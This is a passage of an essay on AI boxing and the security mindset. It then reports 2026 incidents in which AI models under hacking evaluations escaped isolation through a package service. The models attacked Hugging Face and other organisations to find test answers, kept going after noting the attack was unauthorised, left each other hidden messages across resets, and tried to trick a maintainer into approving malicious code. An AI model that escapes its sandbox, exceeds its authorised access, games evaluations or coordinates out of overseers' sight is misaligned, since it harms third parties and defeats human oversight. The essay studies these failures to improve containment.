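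If people can't list every attack, they need a way to defend against attacks they haven't thought of. Security experts have long faced a milder version of this problem. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained no ants, only a card to mail in with an address so the company could send some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He thinks that good security professionals see the world this way all the time, and that most engineers don't, because their work is to make things succeed.

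Yudkowsky's conversation divides this skill into two parts. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper part of the security mindset is looking for mistakes in your own assumptions and, where possible, designing the system so that it doesn't depend on those assumptions.

His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid expects a thief to go after the file, so he hides it, encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could keep encrypting keys and hiding new ones until there were seven keys in seven places. But a thief who found a way to read the whole disk would probably get all seven at once, just as one message might work on every gatekeeper who shares a weakness. Someone with a security mindset would instead store only scrambled versions of the passwords, which are enough to check a login. Nobody then has to assume that the file will stay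 secret, although protecting it is still sensible.

MIRI's dialogue gives another example, a true story about a wrong assumption. Companies often sent automatic emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have considered this attack and dismissed it as unlikely. The assumption that replies went nowhere would have bothered Yudkowsky's expert, whether or not she could think of anyone who would want them.

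The conversation also illustrates the gap between average-case and worst-case safety. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and a googol of them (10¹⁰⁰) make it misbehave. The dangerous share is one in 10²³⁰⁰. If a billion random inputs arrived every second, the program would not misbehave before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may still find a dangerous input by working out where the fault is and writing an input that triggers it. *Paranoia is a Virtue*, part of a guide to secure programming, similarly contrasts ordinary users, who try to avoid whatever went wrong last time, with attackers, who seek it out.

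When the other character says that the difference must be the clever adversary, the expert calls this almost right. The difference is that something is selecting for the rare outcome, whether or not it means any harm. The comparison with boxing is closer than it first appears, because an AI that only wants a high score would be just as good at finding a flaw in its box as one that wanted to escape.

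Someone with a security mindset would therefore try to remove assumptions from a box. One such assumption is that no message will persuade the gatekeeper, which an AI could work very hard to make false. Operators no longer need that assumption if they allow only answers they would be happy to see carried out, as with the low-bandwidth oracle. Yudkowsky goes further and says that developers should never let a system carry out a search whose success would harm them. On this view, developers have already made a mistake if their boxed AI is looking for an escape message, even if no such message exists. Unlike a bank, which can't prevent burglars from existing, developers can choose not to build an AI that searches for ways to escape.

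This is good advice, but nobody yet knows how to follow it reliably, because it means making premise 3 false and current training can't guarantee that. Yudkowsky accepts that extra defences can be wise behind a main one that "is supposed to just work". He also says that two true assumptions are better than one false one. Developers who already have a capable system and can't be sure of its aims may have no better choice than to use several imperfect defences, but they would be wrong to treat these as a substitute for the main defence they lack.

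Some readers doubted that the security mindset is a separate skill. One critic gave the example of PayPal, which succeeded largely because it became good at stopping fraud, even though its founders did not foresee that fraud would be a problem. This is a fair objection to the claim that people without the right mindset always fail. But PayPal could learn from its losses because each fraud cost it money without putting it out of business. Its history is therefore encouraging for developers who box systems that can do only limited harm, but much less so for those planning to box a superintelligence.

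Developers also have fewer examples to copy. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the expert says the maker of a simple website might get by with standard precautions and software that others have checked, but the maker of something very new has to invent the precautions as well.

### Whether the argument assumes unlimited ability

Critics often complain that such arguments give the attacker whatever ability it needs, so no evidence could count against them. They say that when defenders propose a safeguard, proponents assume the AI will find a flaw in it, and when defenders can't find a flaw themselves, proponents take that as proof of how much cleverer the AI is.

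*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess programs as a preview of superintelligence and concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Even the best chess program can't win with only a king left, because no sequence of moves leads to checkmate. The essay also argues that the physics of producing energy is so well understood that any energy source a superintelligence built would probably be one people had at least considered. If the same is true of batteries, a gatekeeper with good advisers has less reason to fear a battery design that nobody could recognise.

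Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces.

These examples are a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence could escape from any box. Yudkowsky's own expert agrees that if a system has no way to misbehave, the enemy's cleverness doesn't matter. But the argument about escape messages requires much less than unlimited ability, because the AI has to find only one message that works and can ignore every plan that depends on a twelfth bounce.

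The complaint also confuses a forecast with a rule of design. When Yudkowsky's expert talks about an AI that gains vast powers in a millisecond, the other character calls this an unreasonable worry. It probably is unreasonable as a forecast, but as a rule of design it means only that a system shouldn't rely on a guess about how fast an AI could gain power if it can easily do without one.

A box that could contain an AI of unlimited ability may have to limit it to answers so short that the box is hardly worth building. Operators who want longer answers therefore have to estimate how capable their system is. Banks make similar estimates about burglars, but they can draw on centuries of burglaries, and AI operators have no comparable record.

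### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real organisations while developers and a government institute were testing the models' hacking skills. The testers had given them tools, told them to break into something, and switched off some of the usual safeguards.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a third set of cases and described them in its *Incident Report*.

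| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, except for a service that installed software | Open by mistake, though the models were told they had none | Deliberately open |
| Outcome | Models reached Hugging Face's systems | Models reached three organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |

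Only OpenAI's models broke out of confinement. Their test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that fetched software packages. This service was a far more complicated channel than a wire to a screen, and the models found a flaw in it that nobody had known about. This is strong evidence that careful operators can overlook a way out of a box with a complicated channel, but much weaker evidence that they can overlook one in a box that sends out only a few words of text.

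Anthropic and its testing partner wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet access, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky's expert worries about. The earliest incident was in April, and nobody found out until July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on because the agents needed it to download tools and the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

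None of the models seems to have had freedom as its goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93 per cent were from that unsolved group. Most agents had already cheated their way to the required answer, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. This behaviour closely resembles that of the imagined AI that breaks out of its computer to get a higher score in Super Mario Brothers, and it makes premise 3 more plausible for systems with no interest in escape for its own sake.

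The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that defenders can't rely on guessing an AI's goal. The company could expect criminals to seek its customers' data or a ransom, but it had much less reason to expect an attack by another company's models trying to pass an exam.

Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One of them, Mythos 5, correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then rejected the idea, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic regards these incidents as more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, though it later partly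 blamed the models. OpenAI's agents had less excuse, since at least one noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and went ahead anyway.

Schneier is more inclined to blame the instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he writes that AISI's agents seem to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not solve the task the intended way. But clearer instructions might not have been enough, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

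The misbehaviour was rare in Anthropic's records, at about one run in 23,500. It was much more common in AISI's tests, where Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access and counted actions that never reached an organisation's systems. Even at the lower rate, a company that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs could still expect some incidents.

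OpenAI's case also tested whether failed attempts give an attacker away. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Any of them could have raised an alarm. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. But the models had first got onto the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this at the time, yet the people who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how serious it was, and the alert that led to a full investigation came only on 19 July. Limiting the number of live attempts only helps if someone is counting them. AISI did better, ending every run within an hour of its alert, although its agents had by then been misbehaving for up to three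 days.

Resetting AI agents has helped less than it should have, because a reset erases a system's memory but not what it has written elsewhere. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI erased the messages in early July without realising their importance, and within days the agents had set up a replacement. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. For a boxed oracle, the writing that survives a reset could include its own earlier answers, if the operators let it read them.

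These systems were capable enough to get into places where they didn't belong, but not to stop people from shutting them down, so people could still repair the problems afterward. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model it held mainly responsible and restricted access to it, and the companies began fixing the flaws. AISI found no evidence that its agents' actions had caused real harm.

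An oracle in a bunker would have had a much harder task than the agents in these incidents. The agents could run programs and try things on other computers, and they could see at once whether each step had worked. An oracle that sends text to one reader gets no such feedback. The incidents also don't show how rare an escape message would be in the oracle's channel, or whether there would be one at all.

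The closest thing to a gatekeeper in any of these cases was a volunteer or employee who maintained a public software project. An AISI agent tried to deceive this maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In this one real case, with something at stake, an ordinary human reader resisted a capable model. AISI was relieved but not reassured, because in several cases the outcome had depended on somebody being alert and not on any technical barrier.
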